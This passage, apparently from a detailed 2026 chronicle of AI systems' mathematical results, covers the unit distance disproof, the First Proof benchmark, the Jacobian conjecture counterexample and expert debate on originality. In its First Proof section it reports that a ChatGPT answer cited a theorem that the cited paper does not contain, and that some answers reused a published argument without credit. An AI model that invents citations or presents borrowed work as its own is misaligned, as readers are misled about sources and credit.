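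Other people had thought of looking for counterexamples in number fields, and Sawin explains why an expert who did so might soon have given up. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take all its integers up to a growing size. The number of usable primes then follows the field's version of the prime number theorem, which has the same main term for every field. Each field therefore gives Erdős's bound again, and nothing suggests that a higher degree helps. The smaller terms differ between fields, but they fluctuate, favouring one field at some sizes and another at others. The advantage of a higher degree appears only if one stops raising the size limit and moves to larger fields instead.

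According to Bloom, to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, and think other number fields worth exploring at length. They would also have had to know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that the towers come from, to see that existing theorems could finish the proof.

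Jacob Tsimerman came close to meeting these conditions. At the suggestion of Boris Alexeev, later the first-named author of the paper on #1196, he briefly looked for a counterexample in families of number fields of bounded degree, but made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing how large the primes and the window should be, and how much splitting to demand, with little intuition as a guide. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage here because they can keep exploring such options for longer without getting overwhelmed. He also warns against calling a proof obvious after seeing it finished.

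Wood, who had not heard of the problem before, believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled it a month earlier and asked for one. She assumes the group would have spent about as much time searching as the nine authors spent studying the model's proof. But she adds that without that proof, there was no particular reason to assemble such a group or for experts to join it. Nobody can test her claim now, since the experts know the answer. Tsimerman's experience counts somewhat against her claim, because he had relevant expertise and was looking for a counterexample. But he worked on it only briefly, and without the discrete geometers and other number theorists in Wood's imagined group.

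If Wood is right, the model contributed mainly by pursuing an unpopular possibility far enough. The Mathematical Association of America's columnist similarly credited the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and making the effort to apply known approaches. The columnist added that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

None of the nine thought the result minor. Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, called it an outstanding achievement. Daniel Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", though he guessed that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find it. Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample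 and a natural, if difficult, extension of Erdős's grid. He thinks it shows that number theory is more useful for such questions than people suspected, but regrets that it brings no new geometric tools.

OpenAI approached these mathematicians and quoted several of them in its announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that in July, on the day he received a Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced he was leaving academia for a job at the company. But their paper also contains the reservations, and it gives a full proof that other number theorists can check.

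### The route through the chain of thought

The published summary for #1196 never mentions the function on which the proof depends. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is also a summary, rewritten by the company, but it is much more informative. It runs to more than 90 pages and includes many of the abandoned ideas.

The model initially worked on a sharper form of the conjecture, in which the upper bound is *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*). A counterexample only has to exceed this bound for every constant *C*, which is a weaker result than the model eventually achieved. It first ruled out some simple constructions. Summing every subset of *d* unit steps in different directions gives *n* = 2ᵈ points but only about ½ *n* log₂ *n* unit distances, fewer than the grid. Roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle, did no better. Powers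 of (3 + 4*i*)/5 led back to the Gaussian integers.

The model then wrote that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps from a field of enormous degree. At first this seemed to be an obstacle to proving the conjecture, but the model went on to write that the degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that number fields "deserve a closer look".

A few pages later, the model calculated that a small prime splitting completely in a field of high degree would give almost *n*² unit distances. "That cannot be right," the summary continues. The model concluded from the known upper bound of *n*^(4/3) that the calculation had left out a large loss, likely from the discriminant. It then considered a tower with a bounded discriminant (relative to its degree) and a fixed prime that always splits, which is the setting of the final proof. But it guessed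 that the gain might be no better than Erdős's and moved on to other kinds of fields.

The model therefore had the central idea early but did not treat it as valuable. Shankar places the breakthrough much later, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". Up to then, he writes, the model had gone quickly through a vast range of ideas, but from that point it worked towards the proof quite methodically. The last pages go through the complete argument several times and test it against results that might contradict it. One of these is Leopold Kronecker's theorem that an algebraic integer with absolute value 1 in every version must be a root of unity. If the theorem applied, it would leave far too few directions, but the model noted that the numbers in its construction have denominators, so the theorem doesn't apply.

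Shankar also observes that most of the text is about finding a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. He suggests that the model had some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. A single chain of thought isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A model that always prefers constructions would look insightful on this problem but waste time on a true conjecture.

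### Larger exponents and simpler proofs

*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin 2026) appeared within days of the announcement and raised the exponent from barely above 1 to 1.014. Most of the improvement comes from using smaller primes. The earlier proofs required primes that split completely, and the smallest of these are typically very large. Sawin allowed primes that split only partly, which imposes weaker conditions on the tower. He let the first 13 odd primes ramify and took factors from 22 primes between 2 and 179. The condition for an infinite tower is then 36 ≤ 12²/4, which holds with equality. He also worked with a smaller group of ideal classes, which reduces the loss in the pigeonhole step. The final calculation divides 3.8822 by 275.055 to get 0.014114.

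Others soon raised the exponent with AI assistance. According to the web page *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a contributor to Bloom's forum used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to choose better sets of primes and reached 1.0318 on 21 May, one day after the announcement. By about 25 May the mathematician Naslund had reached 1.03583, using the same model and several changes to Sawin's argument. Tao still gave this as the record in July. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, treated the choice of primes and powers as an optimisation problem and wrote open-source software to solve it. Sawin showed that this general method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, so it can't reach the upper bound of 4/3.

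Tao's post also describes how people using Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a construction between Erdős's and OpenAI's. The proof needs much less number theory, and instead of using a Golod–Shafarevich tower, it adds the square roots of more and more primes to the Gaussian integers. This makes the discriminant harder to control, so the number of primes used for the factors has to grow with the degree.

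| Construction | Primes used for factors | Degree of the field | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | More and more | Fixed at 2 | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) |
| Mythos | More and more | Grows | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Grows | *n*^(1 + δ) |

The middle construction disproves only the sharper form of the conjecture, since its exponent still goes to 1. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, takes another route through towers of number fields and has the same limitation. Tao can imagine a different history in which someone first found the Mythos construction, as a fairly natural modification of Erdős's, and then used towers to improve it to OpenAI's. On this view, the leap was large because the model took two moderate steps at once.

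### A rediscovery without internet access

A second AI system later arrived at much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system for long proofs. The system generates many strategies in parallel, has other instances of the model look for flaws in them, and starts writing a proof only when one strategy is definite enough to divide into separate tasks. Lin and colleagues ran it on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft, based on towers and special groups of units, that aimed at an explicit exponent above 1. They call this an independent rediscovery of the central architecture of OpenAI's solution.

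The system was disconnected, so it could not look up the answer. The disproof should not have been in the model's training data either, because Google first released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months before the announcement. The people running the system knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem, so the rediscovery has the same selection bias as the repeat runs on #1196. The rediscovery still makes it less likely that the idea depended on something specific to OpenAI's unreleased model.

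### Sums, products and other problems

The method spread within days. One of the first results concerned another well-known conjecture of Erdős's, the sum-product conjecture. The ten numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members (allowing a number to pair with itself) but 42 different products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 55 different sums but only 19 different products. The conjecture is that no large set can have few of both. For a set of *N* numbers, either the sums or the products should number at least *N*^(2−*o*(1)), which is nearly as many as possible.

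In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed sets of real numbers that break this rule. They too used fields whose degree grows with the size of the set, roughly in proportion to log *N*. Each set combines a box of the field's integers, which limits the number of sums, with a box of its units, which limits the number of products. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case Erdős and Szemerédi originally considered.

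*The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, October 2026) proved that the growing degree is essential. Sets of this kind built inside any single number field obey the sum-product conjecture. If such a set has noticeably fewer products than the maximum, almost all its sums are different. The unit distance problem is similar, since according to Tao a field of fixed degree never does better than Erdős's bound.

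Sawin explains why number fields probably won't help with another Erdős problem, which asks how few different distances *n* points can have. In the unit distance problem, every suitable prime factor at least doubles the number of directions. For distinct distances, a prime factor of size *p* contributes only a factor of about 1 + 1/*p*. Even with all the small primes included, the gain grows far more slowly than the discriminant required to include them. Sawin found a similar obstacle to beating the best known construction for unit distances in three-dimensional space.

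In July, a model supplied the main new idea for a follow-on result. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) concerns points in the plane, each with a line through it, and how far every point can be kept from the other points' lines. A first version of the argument gave an exponent of 4/5. According to the acknowledgments, the "decisive new idea" for improving this to the best possible value, 2/3, "is entirely due to GPT-5.6 Pro". The idea was to replace one set in the construction with a particular lattice inside a number field.

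## June to August 2026: counterexamples, constructions and the question of originality

### The First Proof test

On 10 June, three weeks after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, a group of mathematicians published the results of First Proof, a test that counts every failure. Mathematicians contribute questions that they have answered in their own research, but whose answers they have not yet published. The answers should not be in any model's training data, and each attempt can be compared with a human proof.

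In the informal trial round in February, the organisers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them with any AI system. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the models together solved at least six, but some answers were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had guided the models. Originality was even harder to judge. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent."

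*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and wrote down in advance what was new in it, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. In April the contributors tried their questions on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. Two questions were dropped because their answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the remaining ten, so the final set was harder for AI than a random sample of research questions would have been.

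Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were "harnesses", programs that send a problem to existing chatbots and have them check and revise the answers. Liam Price, who had prompted the proof of #1196, was on the team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Tao was on the team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

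| System | Problems passed (of 10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton | 1 | about $1,014 |

Together the systems solved seven problems. The ETH system solved six and might have solved a seventh, but errors on OpenAI's side stopped it from answering Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11, so *Scientific American*'s *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best score as "six or seven". Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, though the humans' perfect score was guaranteed because the contributors chose questions they had already answered.

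### What the judges found about ideas

The referees also assessed whether each answer contained new ideas. The best answer was to Problem 5, which asked whether a quantity can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour if it spreads out like heat, is disturbed by random noise, and gets an extremely sharp push wherever it is zero. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. Like the human proof, the ETH system's answer controlled the push with a recent tool called the stochastic sewing lemma, but it applied the lemma differently and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, and the editors called it novel.

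Problem 2 was a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be, which Richard Schwartz had settled in a recent paper. Schwartz wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published argument to the variant. Some answers followed his paper line by line, down to the labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, without crediting him for the argument. But the ETH answer also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

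Problem 3 tested the kind of connection for which people had praised the models. It concerns weights that add up to 1, each switched on independently with probability *p*. The task was to find the values of *p* for which the total reaches *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. The contributors' main idea was to link this to an old conjecture about sets of numbers with non-negative sums, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A partial solution of that conjecture then settles every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. None of the systems found the link. The ETH system derived a criterion that is a case of the conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but did not identify it as one. It passed because it proved the inequality for other values, including *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* from 6 upwards, which appears to be new.

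The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do on it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months, and both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system solved it. One referee said ChatGPT's proof followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, and no system came close to solving it. ChatGPT's answer attributed to one of Guth's papers a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, but the paper contains no such theorem.

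Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that in some cases the systems were missing "one more critical and unexpected idea".

Problem 7 was the only problem that all four systems passed, and its answer was a counterexample. The contributors had defined a new kind of geometric object and wanted to know whether it can always be shrunk to a point. They spent two or three hours trying to prove a step towards showing that it can, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

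Ten problems are too few for firm conclusions, and the rules excluded unreleased models such as the one that had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Abouzaid and colleagues also note that they cannot yet test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. He had found it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* called the conjecture the biggest in which AI had yet played a part.

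The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of *n* numbers into another list of *n* numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. It is the determinant of the *n*-by-*n* table of rates at which each output changes with each input. If it isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse in a small region around that point, meaning it can be undone there. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that it does, so that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point also has one as a whole.

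For *n* = 1 this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. Alpöge's counterexample has *n* = 3. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*A*, *B*, *C*), where

*A* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*B* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

*C* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is always −2, but the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, so none can exist.

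Anyone can check the three points using fraction arithmetic. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Then *A* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *B* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and *C* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The determinant looks much harder to check, but a substitution makes it short. Where *x* isn't zero, let *s* = 1/*x* and *t* = *y* + 1/*x*. The formulas for *A* and *B* then simplify to

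*A* = *t*² + *st* − *Ct*³ and *B* = 4*t* + 2*s* − 3*Ct*².

Going from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*s*, *t*, *C*) has determinant (−1/*x*²) · 1 · (−*x*³) = *x*. Going from (*s*, *t*, *C*) to (*A*, *B*, *C*) has determinant

*t*(4 − 6*Ct*) − 2(2*t* + *s* − 3*Ct*²) = −2*s* = −2/*x*.

The determinant of the whole map is the product of the two, −2. Since the determinant is a polynomial, it is also −2 where *x* = 0.

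The same substitution shows why several points can go to one place. Eliminating *s* leaves a cubic equation for *t*,

*Ct*³ − 2*t*² + *Bt* − 2*A* = 0.

For most values of *A*, *B* and *C*, the cubic has three different solutions, and each gives a different starting point (*x*, *y*, *z*). The value *s* is half the cubic's slope at that solution. As two solutions approach each other, the slope at each goes to zero, so *x* = 1/*s* goes to infinity. The two starting points therefore go to infinity instead of merging, which is how the map can be three-to-one and still be reversible near every point.

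In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao reaches a similar picture by multiplying polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so one can split it into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Tao starts with the map that multiplies the two factors and adds conditions to reduce it to three dimensions. With the right conditions, the pairs of factors form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a "miracle" for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

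He also thinks brute force alone is very unlikely to have found the map. For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to cancel, but each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

### Where the Jacobian map came from

Specialists in several places quickly confirmed the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

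It is much less clear how Claude found the map. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. But Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, published that week, pointed out that the prompts and the model's output were not public. Outsiders have nothing like the public chat for #1196 or OpenAI's summary for the unit distance problem, so they can't tell which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

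Explanations of the map appeared within days, some also found with the help of AI. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric account to Andy Jiang, who found it using AI and posted it in a comment one day after the announcement. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists an infinite family of examples by Gallagher from 20 July and an explanation by Speyer from 23 July in terms of the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then constructed further maps, including one in five dimensions that sends 12 different points to a typical target.

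Some mathematicians looked for a way a person could have found the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y* and shows that its simplest natural extension, *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, can be one coordinate of a counterexample. The resulting map is the same as Alpöge's up to rescaling. Replacing *x*, *y* and *z* in the formula for *C* by *x*/2, −4*y*/3 and −8*z* gives this polynomial. The route is short, but it appeared in September, when a counterexample was already known to exist.

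The map also disproves other conjectures that mathematicians had shown, over decades, to be true in all dimensions exactly when Keller's is. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) used these links to build explicit counterexamples to one such conjecture, and to turn the map into one of a particularly simple type, though in 90 dimensions.

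### Ten results on 1 August

Two weeks later, OpenAI published results on ten problems. It said there had been no progress on the main question in each for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, produced the results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the text the model generated to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, but OpenAI attributes the mathematical arguments to the model alone. The model also wrote a Lean proof for each result, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none contained a `sorry`.

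| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper bounds on density in high dimensions |
| Error-correcting codes | Much better upper bounds on their size |
| Sofic groups | A group that isn't sofic |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproof |
| Arithmetic circuits | New lower bounds for computing the permanent |
| Two-player quantum games | A general theorem on repeated play |
| Closest vector problem | Proof that even approximate solutions are hard to compute |
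| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Proof in every dimension |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A lower bound that grows faster than exponentially |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems #146 and #180 |

Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had spent a similar amount on without solving them. The company published an account of the reasoning for each result, but the model wrote these accounts itself, so they have the same weakness as GPT-5.4 Pro's later explanation of #1196.

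The group that isn't sofic attracted the most attention. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be performed in sequence, such as the rotations of a cube. SiliconANGLE explains that a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. More precisely, for any finite part of the group, it must be possible to assign a shuffle to each operation so that two conditions hold. Performing two of the shuffles in a row must move almost every card to the same place as the shuffle for the combined operation, and the shuffles for two different operations must send almost every card to different places. With a large enough deck, the share of cards that meet these conditions must get as close to 100% as one likes.

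The whole numbers under addition are an easy case. The number *k* corresponds to moving every card *k* places down, with the cards that fall off the bottom returning to the top. Moving 2 places and then 3 is the same as moving 5, and in a large deck, different small numbers move every card to different places. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody had found a group that fails the test. Showing that a group fails requires ruling out every deck, however large.

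The Ramsey result is about colouring the lines that join every two of *N* points, using *k* colours. If *N* is large enough, some three points must form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, the smallest such *N* is six. Five points can be arranged in a ring, with the lines between neighbours coloured red and the other lines blue, so that no triangle has a single colour.

A simple method avoids such triangles for 2ᵏ points by labelling the points with *k*-digit binary numbers and colouring each line according to the first digit in which its two ends differ. The three points of a one-colour triangle would all have to differ from each other in the same digit, which is impossible because that digit can only be 0 or 1. Using the five-point ring instead multiplies the number of points by five for every two colours, which gives about 2.24ᵏ points. OpenAI's construction settled an open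 question by showing that the number of points can grow faster than 3ᵏ, 100ᵏ or any other fixed number to the power *k*.

The task can't be done with simple building blocks alone. The lines of each colour form a network. If the points of each network can always be divided into at most *r* groups with no line of that colour inside a group, then each point has a list of *k* group numbers, one for each colour. Two points with the same list could not have a line of any colour between them, so there are at most *r*ᵏ points. Doing better requires networks without triangles that need more and more groups.

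Another construction followed on 23 August. Since 1947 mathematicians had wondered whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way to describe each piece of it by complex numbers. The two-dimensional sphere has one, and by 1951 they knew that no other sphere does, except possibly the six-dimensional one. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a dispatch for Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge and Claude found such a structure. An influential 1996 paper had asserted that it could not exist, which may have discouraged people from looking. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has since formally proved a version of their result. Alpöge's paper is nearly 100 pages long, and Mohammed Abouzaid, an organiser of First Proof, called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check".

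### Measuring a proof by its hints

Expert reactions to these results were hard to compare, because each expert meant something different by "original". Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, proposed a measure in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues. He would measure a proof by the length of the shortest string of hints, written as zeros and ones, from which an expert could reconstruct it. He and colleagues in Cambridge informally call this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". In computer science, the Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

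An expert can always replace a hint of *k* binary digits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests a score more like 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof after receiving the hint. He imagines a shared "hint book" that gives common advice short codes, so "Look for a counterexample" might be a single digit.

That would be the first hint for the unit distance problem. Gowers thinks it should count for more than one digit, because most people believed the conjecture. He had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. In information theory, a hint that points to something with probability *p* is worth log₂(1/*p*) digits, so this one would be worth about 4.3 digits to an expert who gave a counterexample a 5 per cent chance.

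The next hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Gowers believes this would get an expert a long way, since it is natural to see the grid as the Gaussian integers and then try other number systems. Will Sawin suggested a third hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. This hint might not have been enough to finish the proof, but an expert could have found many of the remaining tools in the literature. Gowers concludes that the total is "fairly short".

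Gowers contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of Erdős's related conjecture about distinct distances. That proof brought several unexpected tools into the subject, so he suspects an expert would have needed many more hints to find it. When Sébastien Bubeck first told him about the unit distance result, Gowers misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it.

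Nobody has yet turned the proposal into a measurement. The result would depend on which expert receives the hints, and only someone who already knows the proof can write them. Gowers also notes that a hint can be short and still very surprising, a difficulty that First Proof illustrates. For Problem 3, "use the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture" would be a short hint, but none of the four systems found the link. For Problem 2, "adapt Schwartz's proof" is about equally short, and three systems did so without being told.

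A hobbyist tried something similar with the Jacobian map. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* lists hints meant to help Claude find the counterexample again, such as working in three dimensions and looking for a map that is three-to-one rather than two-to-one. The hobbyist, who isn't a mathematician, warned readers to treat the list with caution. The list came from studying the answer, so it can't show how many hints Claude needed the first time.

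### Gowers on examples and the "nose"

Gowers revised his opinion of the models several times that year. In a blog post of 8 May, quoted in *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026), he called a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". On 12 August, after the ten results, Gowers (2026) published a longer analysis, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He calls the results "extraordinarily impressive" and says he had not necessarily expected to see the Ramsey problem solved in his lifetime.

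Gowers starts by observing that the most famous problems solved by AI have almost all involved finding an example or a counterexample. The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group and the Ramsey bound all fit this pattern. It doesn't hold for AI results in general, since at least six of OpenAI's ten are bounds or theorems that cover every case. He claims that AI's strongest theorems are mostly not at the level of its strongest examples.

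Gowers shows that models' strengths can't be described simply as proving statements of the form "there exists", because that form doesn't distinguish examples from other results. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, the theorem is that there exists a number *N* beyond which the rule always holds, but nobody would call it an example. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a statement of nearly the same form, that in every dimension there are two spaces whose ways of measuring length differ as much as possible, up to a constant factor. He did it by choosing the spaces at random, and his result clearly is an example. People who prove general theorems also constantly have to find things that exist, such as a useful intermediate statement.

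Whether an example is also a *counter*example depends on what people believed beforehand. Gowers doubts that many experts were convinced that all groups are sofic, and people had already proposed several ways to construct one that isn't. He had once worked on the Ramsey problem, in the direction that turned out to be correct, so the answer matched his weak expectation.

His explanation is that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and keep trying after many failures. These strengths suit some ways of finding examples better than others. A model can go through a stock of standard examples, choose an object at random, or build one step by step to meet a list of easy conditions. Other methods require a sense of whether one is making progress, such as leaving an object mostly unspecified and using the attempted proof to work out what it has to be, or trying to prove the opposite and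 studying where the attempt fails.

Gowers calls this sense a "nose". It matters most when a search has many branches. If a proof takes eight steps with ten options at each, there are a hundred million routes. Someone who can rule out all but two options at each step has only 256 to try. When Gowers used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress". AlphaProof Nexus showed a similar pattern. The unit distance summary is mixed evidence, since that model identified an obstacle to a proof as a possible route to a counterexample, but did not at first pursue its own central idea.

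Gowers gives two reasons why a nose for good directions might not develop as models grow. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contains few examples of good and bad choices of direction. A system that can search quickly also has less need to choose well. He suggests training models with a penalty for exploring too many dead ends. However, he thinks models will likely overcome the difficulty, probably quite soon, and he makes no claim about what they will never do.

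He also says that a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that they had. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose, in a space where each coordinate has only three possible values, so that no three lie on a line. In *n* dimensions the space has 3ⁿ points, and earlier methods had barely lowered the upper bound below that. The 2016 proof lowered it to about 2.76ⁿ in a few pages, with a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians soon applied the method elsewhere. To convince him, an AI proof should likewise seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

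This is a stricter standard than a short string of hints or a surprising connection, and it depends on expert judgement. Gowers admits it is hard to say exactly what would count, but thinks "we'll recognise it when we see it". He also warns that an idea that looks original might be somewhere in the training data.

### Other explanations for the counterexamples

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had noticed the same pattern in July. His blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) gives an example. In a group with four elements, repeating any operation four times always leads back to the start. About 60 years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the corresponding rule holds for group schemes, more general objects in algebraic geometry. On 11 July a colleague told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for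 which the rule fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page write-up and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line proof written by Claude.

At lunch the following Tuesday, another member of Buzzard's department said that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not thought enough about the question. Buzzard didn't mention that he had once spent a week working hard on the question. He thought his colleague was in the denial stage of grief.

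The colleague's explanation is still worth taking seriously, because it is about the problems rather than the models. Litt gives a more careful version in the paper by Alon and colleagues. Well-known problems with short, clever solutions have been rare, and he suggests two reasons why some remain unsolved. Specialists may all have settled on the wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a subfield they don't know. If so, Litt writes, specialisation has deprived mathematics of some good results. The wrong belief explains the unit distance conjecture well, and perhaps the six-dimensional sphere, but not the Ramsey problem, where Gowers and others had been looking in the right direction.

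Ease of checking may also contribute to the pattern. A reader can verify the Jacobian map in an afternoon, whereas experts may take months to accept a long proof of a general theorem unless it comes with a Lean version. Short counterexamples would then become famous sooner, even if models were equally good at long proofs. Readers can't tell from announcements alone whether the pattern reflects this or a real difference in ability. Epoch AI also points out that announcements don't compare different models on the same problems.

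In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, the security expert Schneier (2026) divides the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Neither category includes a method that is new to all of mathematics, the standard required by Gowers's test. The categories overlap, since the unit distance result belongs to both.

Some readers thought Gowers was more sceptical than he was. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* objected to The Decoder's summary of his post, which had him calling the models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. It also predicted that when someone publishes a proof that could pass his test, people will argue about whether the method was already in the training data.

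## September to December 2026: the largest problems

On 8 September 2026, less than four weeks after Gowers published his analysis, OpenAI released a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Only one had been solved before, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof as the most important yet found by an AI model, by a significant margin.

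### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and time, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the effects of pressure, of friction with neighbouring parcels (the term with ν), which evens out differences in speed, and of *f*. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

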